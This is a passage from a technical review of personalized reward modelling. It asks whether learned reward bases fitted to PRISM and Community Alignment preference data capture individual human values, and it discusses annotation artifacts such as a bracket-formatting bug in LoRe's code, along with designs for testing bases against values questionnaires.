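A method may find no individual differences because it is bad at detecting them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore simulated 60 users who each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. All of them judged responses from the same pool. Otherwise, a model could detect which user a response was written for. The data contained 14,400 comparisons, or 240 per user, roughly as many as in Community Alignment.

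In one run, a single shared direction predicted 52.2% of the choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91.1%. Over four runs, a user's own direction was on average 40 points more accurate than another user's. If real people had differed this strongly and in this form, the method would almost certainly have detected it.

However, the differences planted among the simulated users were simpler than one might expect from ten concepts. With just one basis, the model predicted 89.0% of choices. A single basis allows only two rankings of the responses, one for users with a positive weight and the reverse for users with a negative weight, so most of the simulated disagreement was between two groups with opposite preferences. The researchers also left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent, and the simulated users never made mistakes. Real users make mistakes, and their differences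 are probably less extreme.

High accuracy also didn't mean that the fitted directions matched what each simulated user cared about. The researchers checked whether each user's fitted direction was closer to that user's planted direction than to anyone else's, and for roughly half of the users it wasn't. Their method beat LoRe by about 16 points on average, but treating the fitted weights as personal profiles would still often have meant describing the wrong person.

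The other control used PRISM's real embeddings. The researchers chose a direction, removed the existing differences between chosen and rejected responses along it, and added an artificial difference so that one group of users preferred one end and another group preferred the opposite end. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial signal to 83% with it. Predictions from a user's own direction were 88% accurate, compared with 57% for a shared direction. PRISM therefore has enough comparisons per user to reveal a strong difference of this kind.

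The weaker of the two reported signals was still very strong. It was half as long as a typical embedding difference. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of its length, so the artificial difference was about 32 times as large as normal for a single direction. The control therefore doesn't show whether the method would detect a modest difference in how much people care about tradition.

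Making the signal another eight times stronger left accuracy at 83%, but reduced the alignment between the learned span and the planted direction from 0.67 to 0.10. A very strong signal remains usable even when the bases barely align with it, so bases that mostly represent something else can still give good predictions about individuals.

### No differences, or none recoverable here?

The questionnaires show that people differ in their values. The negative results concern whether those differences appear as separate reward directions in these datasets. Eldagla and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from this representation and amount of data.

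The amount of data seriously limits PRISM. Suppose researchers already knew the right axis, and a user picked the more traditional of two responses 60% of the time. With 15 comparisons, the standard error would be about 13 points, so this preference would be indistinguishable from indifference. With 225 comparisons, the standard error would fall to about 3 points, and the preference would be detectable. Community Alignment's negative result is therefore much more informative, at least for preferences that apply to most pairs.

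Both negative results rely on frozen embeddings from a single reward model. Its developers trained it to predict general preferences, and its final embedding may have lost information about qualities people disagree on. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that giving reward models a user profile helped some underlying language models and not others, so another model might produce different results. But Lee and colleagues trained their whole language model on the users' choices and still gained only 1.7 points on PRISM. Their 8-billion-parameter model was only 0.7 points more accurate than their smaller one.

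The choice of test pairs also matters. If one response is plainly better, nearly everyone picks it, and the pair reveals little about personal tastes. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) tries to avoid such pairs by filtering PRISM and another collection of real users' choices. Its benchmark keeps requests that a language model rates as suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five automated judges disagree strongly. Even so, an ordinary fine-tuned reward model predicts about 63% of the choices in the PRISM part, according to *P-GenRM* (2026). Disagreement among automated judges evidently doesn't guarantee that people are evenly split. Pairs on which several real users had disagreed would make a better test.

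Real differences in values could fail to show up in user deviations for several reasons. People may not want a chatbot to reflect their values, like the PRISM participant who gave "values" a zero. The effect may also be too weak to detect with the number of comparisons available. Collecting more choices would help in the second case but not the first.

Or a person's values may affect different requests in different ways. Someone might want deference to elders in advice about a family farm but not about medication. A single reward direction scores deference by the same rule in both cases, so the two preferences could cancel out in the fit. Detecting them would require weights that depend on the request.

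## Could a basis be an artifact of how the data was made?

Training moves the bases towards anything that separates chosen from rejected responses, or one user's choices from another's. If a stray quotation mark reliably appears in rejected responses, learning to detect it raises the Bradley-Terry likelihood just as much as learning a value. An annotation artifact is a regularity that comes from how researchers collected or processed the choices, not from what people value. A basis built on an artifact can predict very well, because the test data usually contains the same artifact.

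### Brackets around the losing response

Eldagla and colleagues found such a case when they ran the code that Bose and colleagues had released for LoRe. The code stored each chosen response as plain text, but each rejected response as a list containing the text. A chat template, which adds the markers a language model expects around a conversation, then printed the list the way the programming language Python displays one, with square brackets, quotation marks and commas. The model therefore received "Talk to your father first" as plain text if a user chose it, but inside quotation marks and brackets if the user rejected it.

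Such marks probably shift an embedding in roughly the same direction whatever the response is about. Suppose they lower one number in the embedding by 5, while the two responses in each pair differ by 1 in how caring they are, and the chosen response is not always the more caring one. A basis that depends only on that number gives every chosen response a five-point lead, or a 99% chance of winning. A basis for care gives the chosen response a one-point lead in some pairs and a one-point deficit in others, so it fits the data far worse than the basis that detects the marks.

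All of LoRe's bases converged on the direction that encoded the brackets. The brackets marked the losing response for every user, and LoRe requires each user's weights to sum to one, which lets anything all users share appear in every basis.

Held-out accuracy with the faulty code was about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the untrained Skywork reward model, and the bases no longer collapsed. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because these had no rejected response, and the code had embedded the missing response as an empty pair of brackets. The dataset was evidently PRISM, since they had to recompute PRISM's embeddings because of the fault.

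The model had learned the rule "the response in brackets loses". Held-out testing checks whether a model has merely memorized its training examples, and it didn't catch the fault because the code had formatted the test pairs in the same way, so the rule was true of every one of them too. Testing on new users or repeating the random split wouldn't have exposed the rule either.

The 98% accuracy was itself a warning, since people are too inconsistent and disagree with one another too much for any reward model to predict their choices that well. Another user's reward direction, picked at random, would also have predicted a user's choices almost perfectly, which would have shown that the model's accuracy had nothing to do with individual taste.

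Eldagla and colleagues attribute LoRe's higher published accuracies to this fault, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team. They may well be right, but the published figures don't resemble what the faulty code produced. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% on PRISM, whereas the faulty code reached 98%. They also reported only 62.5% for a single shared reward, although one shared direction is enough to detect brackets. Perhaps the published runs used another version of the code, or the fault affected only some of the data, so it is unclear how much of LoRe's published advantage came from the brackets.

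The released code had a second fault. An optional penalty pulls the bases towards the pretrained reward model's own direction, but the code took that direction from the wrong layer. It loaded the model without its scoring head and used one column of the last remaining linear layer, which is part of the model's internal processing and has nothing to do with scoring. Anyone who used this column to check whether a basis resembled the pretrained model, or predicted better than it, would have got a meaningless answer. Eldagla and colleagues loaded the correct head and switched the penalty off when they tested LoRe, so this fault can't explain LoRe's poor results in their comparison.

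### What people's choices reward

The annotators never saw the brackets, but they do see most other possible sources of artifacts, such as headings and bullet points, and may react to them. Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for qualities that predict which response is preferred in seven preference datasets, without choosing the qualities in advance (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2026). For each dataset, they trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of paired responses. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for any one pair.

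A language model then described each feature based on five pairs, and another model applied the description to 300 new pairs to test it. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed this test. When the researchers used principal components of the differences instead, fewer than five of 32 passed. This casts doubt on attempts to name the components found by Luo and colleagues, who also ran principal component analysis on embedding differences, though with different embeddings.

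Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length stays the same. LMArena, in the table, is a website where visitors compare chatbots.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Direct and on topic | +36 |
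| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |

These are correlations, so a feature may stand in for something else that people care about. For example, annotators tended to reject responses that recommended eco-friendly options, apparently because those responses wandered off the subject. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Widespread indifference to the environment is also less likely because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, though this is weaker evidence. Yet if a basis captured this feature, its lowest-scoring responses would recommend eco-friendly options and its highest-scoring ones would leave them out, so a reader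 might well name it "indifference to the environment".

### Length

In many preference datasets, longer answers are chosen more often, but Community Alignment shows almost no such tendency. Eldagla and colleagues found that always picking the response with more words correctly predicts 50.8% of 66,540 held-out choices, and always picking the one with more characters predicts 49.6%. A general preference for longer answers therefore can't explain the accuracy of their population direction on this dataset.

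This control is less reassuring about individual bases, because it averages over users. If half of the users picked the longer response 80% of the time and the other half picked it 20% of the time, word count would predict 50% of all choices. Users would still differ strongly in their preference for length, and a basis could easily capture that difference. Computing word-count accuracy separately for each user would show whether users differ in this way.

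Length could also matter only when other things are equal. If longer answers tend to be less direct, a liking for detail and a dislike of rambling could cancel out in the overall figure. The control also doesn't cover formatting, and bullet points have a huge effect in the same dataset where word count has almost none.

### Habits of annotators

Some annotators may tend to pick whichever response appears first. This habit mostly adds noise to a reward model, because an embedding represents a response's text, not its position on the screen. The habit could produce a basis only if position correlated with content. For example, if the interface always showed one chatbot's answers first, annotators who favour the first position would appear to prefer that chatbot's style.

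Showing the responses in random order prevents this. Movva and colleagues shuffled the two responses in their copy of the data as a precaution, but shuffling afterwards can't undo the effect of a fixed order on the original choices.

Shortcuts are more worrying because they depend on the text. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may go by superficial features, and that they judge a response with both strengths and weaknesses by whatever stands out at the time. Annotators may have no preference about answers to greetings and routine factual questions, but they still have to rate them.

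A shortcut that some annotators use consistently can produce a basis, whereas random carelessness only weakens the signal. If hurried annotators picked the tidier-looking response while patient ones read both, user weights would separate the two groups. The resulting basis would predict new choices and return when the model is refitted, even though it would describe how fast people work. Recording the time each choice takes would help detect this, and showing some pairs twice in opposite orders would measure both carelessness and the habit of choosing by position. For responses with mixed qualities, the paper suggests collecting a separate rating for each quality.

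### Topics that users bring with them

A user's weights can also reflect what they ask about, for example if they ask mainly for recipes. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels most of the topic information in their embeddings, but not the qualities that make an answer good on that topic.

One feature Movva and colleagues found in PRISM is whether a response to a question about abortion gives substantive information. It raises the win rate by 11 points and occurs in only 4% of pairs. Users who never asked about abortion made no choices that bear on this feature, so a fit that penalizes individual deviations should not give them an unusual weight on it. Users who did ask may get a large weight. The weights would then separate people who raised the subject from people who didn't, even if everyone wanted a substantive answer.

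### Responses that are too alike

The data can also hide a real value, because the bases can represent only differences that the responses contain. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, their embeddings don't differ on secular versus traditional values, and no number of choices can reveal who would have preferred a traditional answer.

Before they built Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how serious this problem is (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They prepared three responses to each of 60 everyday prompts. Most sets covered one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. For a question about redecorating a living room, for example, one response emphasized personal style and another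 durability.

About 15,000 people in five countries chose between these responses and a language model's default answer. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. When the researchers sampled four responses at a time, 60–80% of the sets had no response expressing traditional values, and the same range held for survival values. At that rate, a PRISM user who had the average 5.7 conversations would see a traditional option at the start of only one or two.

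The participants' choices were spread widely over both dimensions, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that people differ in the values they want from a chatbot. Some of this spread must be chance. Each person saw 20 prompts, or about seven per dimension if the two dimensions had equal shares. With responses scored 0, 0.5 and 1, the average scores of people who chose at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. If each person's choices on half of the prompts predicted their choices on the other half, that would be stronger evidence of lasting differences.

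To avoid similar responses, Zhang and colleagues ask one model for four responses that express different values. Alignment methods learned more about people's varied preferences from these responses than from ordinary responses sampled from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used this approach for Community Alignment, so similar responses are a plausible reason why value bases might be missing from PRISM, but a weaker one for Community Alignment.

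The remedy may have created its own artifact. A model that has to produce "diverse values" for an ordinary request will sometimes bring up a value the request doesn't call for, which probably explains the many irrelevant mentions of sustainability in the data.

### When is a stylistic basis an artifact?

A stylistic basis can reflect real differences in taste rather than an artifact of the data. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate effect of each feature for each Community Alignment annotator. The effect of using paragraphs instead of lists varied most between annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most variable feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

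The researchers then adjusted this one feature to each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved AUC on the remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. The gain is small but statistically significant, so real users do differ predictably, at least in this taste. This qualifies the finding by Eldagla and colleagues that user deviations don't help on the same dataset. One known feature is easier to estimate than a set of weights on learned bases, and AUC can change when accuracy doesn't.

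We can reasonably call a pattern an artifact if it would disappear when the same people judged the same content but the data was collected differently. The brackets disappear when someone corrects the code. A preference for whichever response comes first switches to the other response when the order is swapped, and a hurried annotator should rely less on a shortcut when given more time. A taste for paragraphs should persist through all these changes, which makes it a real preference.

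A preference for paragraphs or blunt answers may or may not express a value. One person may like paragraphs because bullet points leave out the reasoning, and another because paragraphs look less like a business presentation.

People's own explanations provide some evidence here. According to Zhang and colleagues, 28% of the annotations in Community Alignment include a written reason for the choice. Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs with such reasons and found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the about four features active for the pair, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Many of the features thus correspond to something the annotators noticed, which the brackets could not have done. But people are often wrong about why they chose something, and a reason like "easier to read" doesn't reveal a value.

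### Checks that separate the cases

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format both responses identically and read the exact text the model receives | Brackets, missing text and other processing faults | Shortcuts and other habits of annotators |
| Replace the choices with coin flips before any processing | Marks that the code attaches to winners or losers | Anything that influenced the original choices |
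| Hold out whole prompts | Memorized responses | Artifacts that occur with every prompt |
| Have all users judge the same responses | Differences that come only from topic | Differences in haste or care |
| Test on another dataset | Faults and conventions peculiar to one dataset | Artifacts that both datasets share |

When labels are flipped at random, it matters whether this happens before or after the embeddings are computed. Eldagla and colleagues flipped them afterward and refitted their model, and accuracy fell to 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment. The same procedure would also have given about 50% on LoRe's faulty data, because the brackets would have been on the response labeled the winner only half the time.

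If coin flips instead set the labels before formatting, the faulty code would put brackets around whichever response was randomly labeled as rejected, and a model trained on these meaningless choices would still be about 98% accurate. Any accuracy clearly above 50% in this test would reveal a fault in the processing.

Holding out whole prompts matters because one conversation turn often produces several pairs. If a user picks one of four responses, the winner appears in three pairs. Splitting the data by pair can put the same winner in both training and test data, so a model can do well by remembering it. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole turns.

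The best protection against the effect of topic is to compare people who judged the same responses. Community Alignment has over 2,500 sets of responses that were each judged by at least ten people. Researchers could fit user weights on other prompts, then test whether those weights predict which response each person picks in these sets. Any success would have to come from differences between the people, since they all saw the same prompt and responses.

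Shuffling identities is a related test. *ComPO* (2025) trains language models on preferences from Reddit, each labeled with the name of the community it came from. Performance falls considerably when random names replace the real ones, so the names carry useful information. But Reddit communities also differ in what they discuss, so a wrong name could give a model wrong information about the subject as well as the community's taste.

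A direction that encodes brackets would be useless on a correctly processed dataset, so testing it on other data would reveal the problem. The exception is if the same faulty code had prepared both datasets. But a basis can fail to transfer without being an artifact. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. People may want jokes in one place and not in another. PRISM and Community Alignment make a fairer comparison because annotators for both were asked to start conversations about values. Yet PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ mainly in content. A basis learned from one could therefore fail to transfer to the other because responses in the second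 dataset don't vary in the quality the basis represents.

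## Do learned bases match Schwartz values or moral foundations?

No published study appears to have compared learned reward bases, or users' weights on them, with people's scores on a Schwartz or moral-foundations questionnaire. The strongest of the four claims, that user weights track an independent measure of a person's values, is therefore untested. Eldagla and colleagues compared their population direction with concept vectors made from text, not with people's questionnaire scores. Many other papers report language models' answers to value questionnaires, but those results describe the models, not the people whose choices trained a reward model.

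Some studies have collected part of the data this comparison needs. In *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 681 people rated how similar GPT-4o's responses to real queries were to their own thoughts, then took a 21-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). There were 104 queries with five responses each, and about 46 people rated each response, or roughly 35 ratings per person. For every response and each of the ten values, the researchers correlated people's ratings with their value scores. Of these 5,200 correlations, 549 were statistically significant and larger than 0.3 in absolute value.

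If people's values were unrelated to their ratings, samples of 46 people would still produce roughly 220 such correlations. So people's values really are linked to the responses they agree with, though perhaps two in five of the listed correlations are due to chance. But people may agree with a response without wanting it from a chatbot, and Han and colleagues didn't fit reward bases to the ratings.

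Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, started instead from questionnaire (PVQ) scores for 959 Americans and used 152 of these profiles to steer a language model's advice. With their best method, the values another language model found in the advice had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the person's priorities, compared with 0.13 without personalization. But they say that predicting users' choices was not their goal, and they didn't ask the people behind the profiles which advice they preferred.

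A third study, *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró et al., 2017), uses both kinds of questionnaire but does not study chatbots.

| Data | People | What they did | Value questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 1,500 | Chose between chatbot responses | None, but participants describe their guiding principles in their own words |
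| Community Alignment | about 15,000 | Chose between chatbot responses | None |
| Han and colleagues | 681 | Rated agreement with chatbot responses | PVQ, 21 items |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | 959 | Supplied profiles for steering | PVQ, 57 items |
| Kalimeri and colleagues | 7,633 | Browsed the web or used a phone for a month | PVQ and Moral Foundations Questionnaire |

Zhang and colleagues computed each participant's position on two value dimensions from that person's choices between responses. Comparing user weights with these positions would be circular, so the positions can't replace a questionnaire.

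### What would a match look like?

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle and is mostly about how they relate to one another. People who prioritise tradition tend to prioritise its neighbour, conformity, as well, but not self-direction, which is on the opposite side. Researchers usually divide the circle into four groups, with openness to change opposite conservation (tradition, conformity and security), and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement).

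In an idealized version, two numbers describe a person: a, for openness over conservation, and b, for self-transcendence over self-enhancement. If we place openness at 0 degrees and self-transcendence at 90, the person's priority for a value at angle θ is

priority(θ) = a cos θ + b sin θ

Two bases could therefore reproduce all ten priorities. Someone with a = 1 and b = 0 has a priority of 1 for openness, −1 for conservation and 0 for the values halfway between them.

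We could describe the same circle with other axes. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) also uses two broader contrasts from Schwartz's theory. One is between growth (openness and self-transcendence) and self-protection, and the other is between social focus (self-transcendence and conservation) and personal focus. These are the first two axes rotated by 45 degrees. If a model learned exactly these contrasts, its growth basis would have a correlation of about 0.7 with both openness and self-transcendence. That basis would look like a muddle of two values even though the basis set matched Schwartz's theory perfectly.

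Checking whether basis 3 is "benevolence" is therefore not a fair test, and re-mixing the bases can also change basis 3 without changing any prediction. A fair test compares the whole arrangement of values with the whole set of bases. Because re-mixing can stretch the circle of values into an ellipse, the test has to use quantities that re-mixing can't change, such as each user's complete reward direction.

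To test whether reward directions follow Schwartz's arrangement of values, we could compute a vector for each value by subtracting the average reward direction of users who score low on it from the average for those who score high, then check whether neighbouring values have similar vectors. The vectors being compared should come from different users, for example tradition from one half and conformity from the other. People who score high on tradition tend to score high on conformity too, so if both vectors came from the same users, the two groups of high scorers would share many members, and their averages would be similar even if users' rewards were pure noise.

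According to Kalimeri and colleagues, the original five moral foundations fall into two groups, the "individualizing" foundations of care and fairness and the "binding" foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. They are not arranged in a circle as Schwartz values are, so a match would mean that people who score high on the binding foundations have similar reward directions, which differ from those of people who score high on the individualizing ones.

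### Correlating user weights with questionnaire scores

The most direct test is to have the same people choose between responses and fill in a values questionnaire. Researchers should then predict each value score from all K of a person's weights together, because re-mixing the bases changes the individual weights but not the accuracy of that prediction.

Noise in both measures will make any link look weaker than it is. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people. It is also the correlation we would expect if we measured the same people twice. For two measures with independent errors,

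observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of weights × reliability of questionnaire)

Suppose some mixture of user weights has a true correlation of 0.5 with tradition, the weights have a reliability of 0.2, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.19. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only about 0.37.

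With 200 users, the standard error of the observed correlation is about 0.07. A single test planned in advance would detect a correlation of 0.19 about three times in four. But testing eight weights against ten values means making 80 comparisons, about four of which would look significant by chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons lowers the chance of detecting the real link to about one in five, and raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 500 users.

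Using all the weights together can produce a correlation by chance. Eight columns of random numbers, fitted to the value scores of 200 people, will on average account for 4% of the variation. That is a correlation of about 0.2, as large as the real effect in the example. Researchers therefore need to fit the prediction on some people and test it on others.

The questionnaire's reliability of 0.7 is realistic. Kalimeri and colleagues estimated reliability from how consistently people answered the items for each value. Their estimates ranged from 0.60 for tradition to 0.86 for achievement, and from 0.73 to 0.82 for the five moral foundations. Shorter questionnaires are usually less reliable, and the 21-item PVQ has only about two items for each of its ten values.

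The reliability of 0.2 for user weights is a guess and may be too high, since user deviations didn't improve predictions on PRISM or Community Alignment. Researchers could measure it by keeping the bases fixed, fitting weights to two halves of each user's choices, and correlating the two sets of weights. If the noise in different choices is independent, collecting four times as many choices from each person would raise the reliability from 0.2 to 0.5 and the observed correlation in the example from 0.19 to 0.30.

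Even a reliable correlation could come from a third factor, such as age or political sympathies, which researchers would still have to rule out.

### How strong a link should we expect?

Work that predicts values from online behaviour gives a rough guide. Kalimeri and colleagues split people at the median of each questionnaire score and trained a classifier to tell the high half from the low half using the websites and apps people used. They scored the classifier by AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random person from the high half above a random person from the low half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

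For Schwartz's values, AUC was around 60%. The moral foundations were slightly easier to predict, with AUCs from 58% for fairness to 67% for purity. The same method predicted gender with an AUC of 90%, so the data contained plenty of information about people but little about their values. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, and 67% to about 0.37.

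Kalimeri and colleagues also cite earlier work that classified values from people's words on social media about equally well, with AUCs of 56% to 61%. They cite correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 for the Big Five personality traits, which are easier to predict.

An observed correlation of 0.2 between user weights and a value score would therefore be a respectable result. The browsing classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on the questionnaire scores, whereas reward bases are trained only on choices. But a choice between two answers written to express opposite values may reveal more than a visit to a shopping site. Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that people express their values only on certain occasions, and researchers can create such occasions. A correlation of 0.7 would be grounds to suspect an error, because it would be near the maximum that noise in the questionnaire allows.

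Some of the successful predictors also show how a link could be indirect. Using Bible apps and visiting Fox News helped identify people who scored high on purity. Both are sensible signs of purity, but also of religion and politics.

### Labelling the responses for values

A second design, which needs no questionnaire, is to label many responses for the values they express and measure how much of the variation in the basis scores those labels explain. Researchers would also have to label length, tone and formatting, and count only the variation that the value labels explain beyond those. The result depends on how well researchers can detect values in text.

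As of 2026, classifiers are poor at detecting specific values in text. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, trained classifiers on about 74,000 English sentences from news articles and political manifestos, each labelled for 19 refined Schwartz values. The best combination of classifiers had an average F1 of 0.33 over the 19 values. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, so a classifier that scored a third on both would have an F1 of 0.33. Detecting whether a sentence expressed any value at all was much easier, with an F1 of about 0.73.

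Broader categories help somewhat. Yeste and Rosso reached 0.58 for growth versus self-protection, the easiest of the opposed pairs. Scores for chatbot responses could probably be higher, because a single sentence gives little context and the researchers used only models that run on a consumer graphics card.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested a more relevant case, in which GPT-4o-mini rated complete pieces of advice on a six-point scale for each value. Its ratings correlated at 0.48 with those of 51 human readers. If a basis scored responses exactly as those readers did, the model's labels would explain only about 23% of the variation in that basis (0.48 squared). A low percentage in this design could therefore mean either that the bases have little to do with values or that the labels are bad.

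People also find the task hard. The readers rated values that were supposed to be irrelevant to the advice 3.2 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.4 for the values that mattered most. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite earlier studies in which language models agreed with the human consensus more closely than individual annotators did. Language models may therefore be the best labellers available, even though the human consensus they match is weak.

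Some errors are systematic. *VALUEFLOW*, by Kim and colleagues, had several language models rate the same texts from −10 (against a value) to 10 (for it). The models disagreed about whether the text was for or against the value on 48% of the items. When the models ranked the texts instead, disagreement fell to 29%. Ranking suits preference data because the responses already come in pairs.

*Value Faces* (2025) describes a related fault in the open model Gemma 3, which in early tests often rated a value as "opposed" when it was only absent from a conversation. Changing the instructions cut the number of "opposed" ratings from 767 to 359 over the same 245 conversations.

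The labels may also measure the wrong thing. Han and colleagues asked people how similar texts from two existing value-labelled collections were to their own thoughts, then checked whether people who held the labelled value agreed with the text more. They did for only 5% of the texts from one collection, ValueNet, and 10% from the other. Small samples will have hidden some real links, but these percentages are still very low. A text can be about tradition without appealing to traditional people, and a reward basis depends on what appeals to people. This makes it less reassuring that Kim and colleagues' ranking method agrees with ValueNet's labels on 87% of texts.

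Researchers could avoid part of the problem by using responses written to separate values from style. *EValueSteer* (2025) contains pairs in which only one response fits a user's values, and how well each response fits the user's preferred style can vary independently. A mixture of bases that represents family loyalty should score the loyal answer higher whether it is warm or cold. If the mixture scores the warmer answer higher regardless of loyalty, it represents style. The value labels still come from how the responses were written, so this design can test what the bases reward but not which people hold which values.

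### Comparing whole spans

The third design makes a concept vector for each value, in the same embedding space as the bases, and compares the span of these vectors with the span of the bases. Let Q_V be a table whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the bases, and let Q_C be the same for the value vectors. The singular values of

Q_Vᵀ Q_C

are the cosines of the "principal angles" between the spans. The largest is the best alignment that any direction in one span has with any direction in the other, the next is the best alignment at right angles to those, and so on. A cosine of 1 means that the spans share a direction. Re-mixing the bases changes none of these numbers.

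Chance matches are larger when searching two spans for their best alignment than when comparing two single directions. Two random spans of eight and ten dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space have a largest cosine of about 0.09, compared with about 0.016 for a typical pair of single directions. The highest cosine between the population direction and any of the eleven concepts was 0.077, which would be unremarkable as the best match between two spans. Comparing scores on real responses would be a better test than comparing raw vectors, because the spans may differ only in directions along which responses hardly vary.

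If the value vectors lie inside the span of the learned bases, some mixture of bases can represent each value, but other mixtures may represent response length or tone. Calling them value bases would be justified only if the bases lie inside the span of the value vectors, because they would then represent nothing except values. Neither result would show that real users differ along the shared directions.

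The value vectors could come from Poole and Jahanbakhsh's collection of 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. Each scenario has one short response for each side, and they kept only pairs in which language models judged both sides about equally defensible. This filter should reduce the contrast between good and bad answers that dominated the eleven-concept library, although language models wrote and checked all the texts.

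Psychologists' own wording is another possible source. The longer PVQ has 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values, such as a description of someone who thinks it is important to have a good time. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) found that embeddings of these descriptions recover Schwartz's dimensions about as well as human data do. But this means language models' embeddings already contain some of Schwartz's structure before any training on preferences, so a learned span might show part of the circle only because it lies in that space. Researchers would need to compare it with random spans of the same size, and with spans fitted to choices whose labels had been flipped at random.

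Learned bases are also more likely to form part of Schwartz's circle than all of it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found self-enhancement values, such as power and status, the hardest to bring out in a model's advice, perhaps because developers train models to be cautious and helpful to others. If the responses express only part of the circle, a fair comparison would cover only that part.

### What would a mismatch mean?

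Chat preferences may have little to do with broad values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those, or about one in 430 of all the requests, involved a conflict between values from different parts of Schwartz's circle. The researchers call this estimate conservative because they ignored conflicts in other kinds of request and in later turns. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, most of an ordinary user's choices would concern code, facts and wording. Learned bases could therefore predict those choices well, as developers intend, without having any relation to Schwartz's values.

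This defence is weaker for PRISM, because participants were asked to discuss values or a controversial subject in about 61% of the conversations. If weights learned from enough of each person's choices in those conversations still didn't correlate with their answers to a good values questionnaire, that would be strong evidence against interpreting the bases as values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that descriptions of raters' values help to explain why they disagree, which is some evidence that values matter for people's judgements of text.

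The questionnaires don't give a definitive list of human values either. Schwartz expanded his list from ten values to 19 by dividing the circle more finely. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) uses a version of Moral Foundations Theory with liberty as a sixth foundation, and notes that researchers keep adding new ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* also adopts six foundations as preset bases, but liberty isn't one of them. Kim and colleagues add lists of duties and rights to both theories for broader coverage.

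A basis could therefore represent something that people care about deeply but that neither questionnaire measures as a separate dimension. For example, some people may want an assistant to admit what it doesn't know, whether the question is medical, legal or personal, even if that makes its answers less helpful. Such a basis would probably correlate only weakly with several of Schwartz's values, and a researcher might dismiss it as noise.

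Still, if gaps in the questionnaires could explain away every failure to match, no result could count against the bases. Someone who thinks a mixture of bases represents intellectual honesty can test this by writing a dozen questions about it that don't mention chatbots and giving them to the same users. If the answers are consistent and predict the weights of people who weren't used to find the mixture, intellectual honesty is a real candidate even though Schwartz didn't list it.

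## What changes if the bases are named in advance?

Learned bases are hard to match with a questionnaire because they have no names. A developer can avoid this by first listing dimensions such as care and authority, then having people or a language model score every response on each one, and learning only the user weights.

### Why fixed scores fix the axes

Let φ(x, y) stand for the K named scores of response y to prompt x. The reward of user u is then

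r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀ w_u

This is the factorized formula with φ(x, y) in place of the learned basis scores e(x, y)ᵀV. Re-mixing the scores with R and the weights with R⁻¹ would still leave every prediction unchanged, but the mixed scores would no longer match the ratings of care and authority. If we keep the ratings as they are, two sets of weights w and w′ make the same predictions only if

(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))ᵀ (w − w′) = 0

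for every pair of responses. As long as the score differences vary in K independent ways, the only solution is w = w′.

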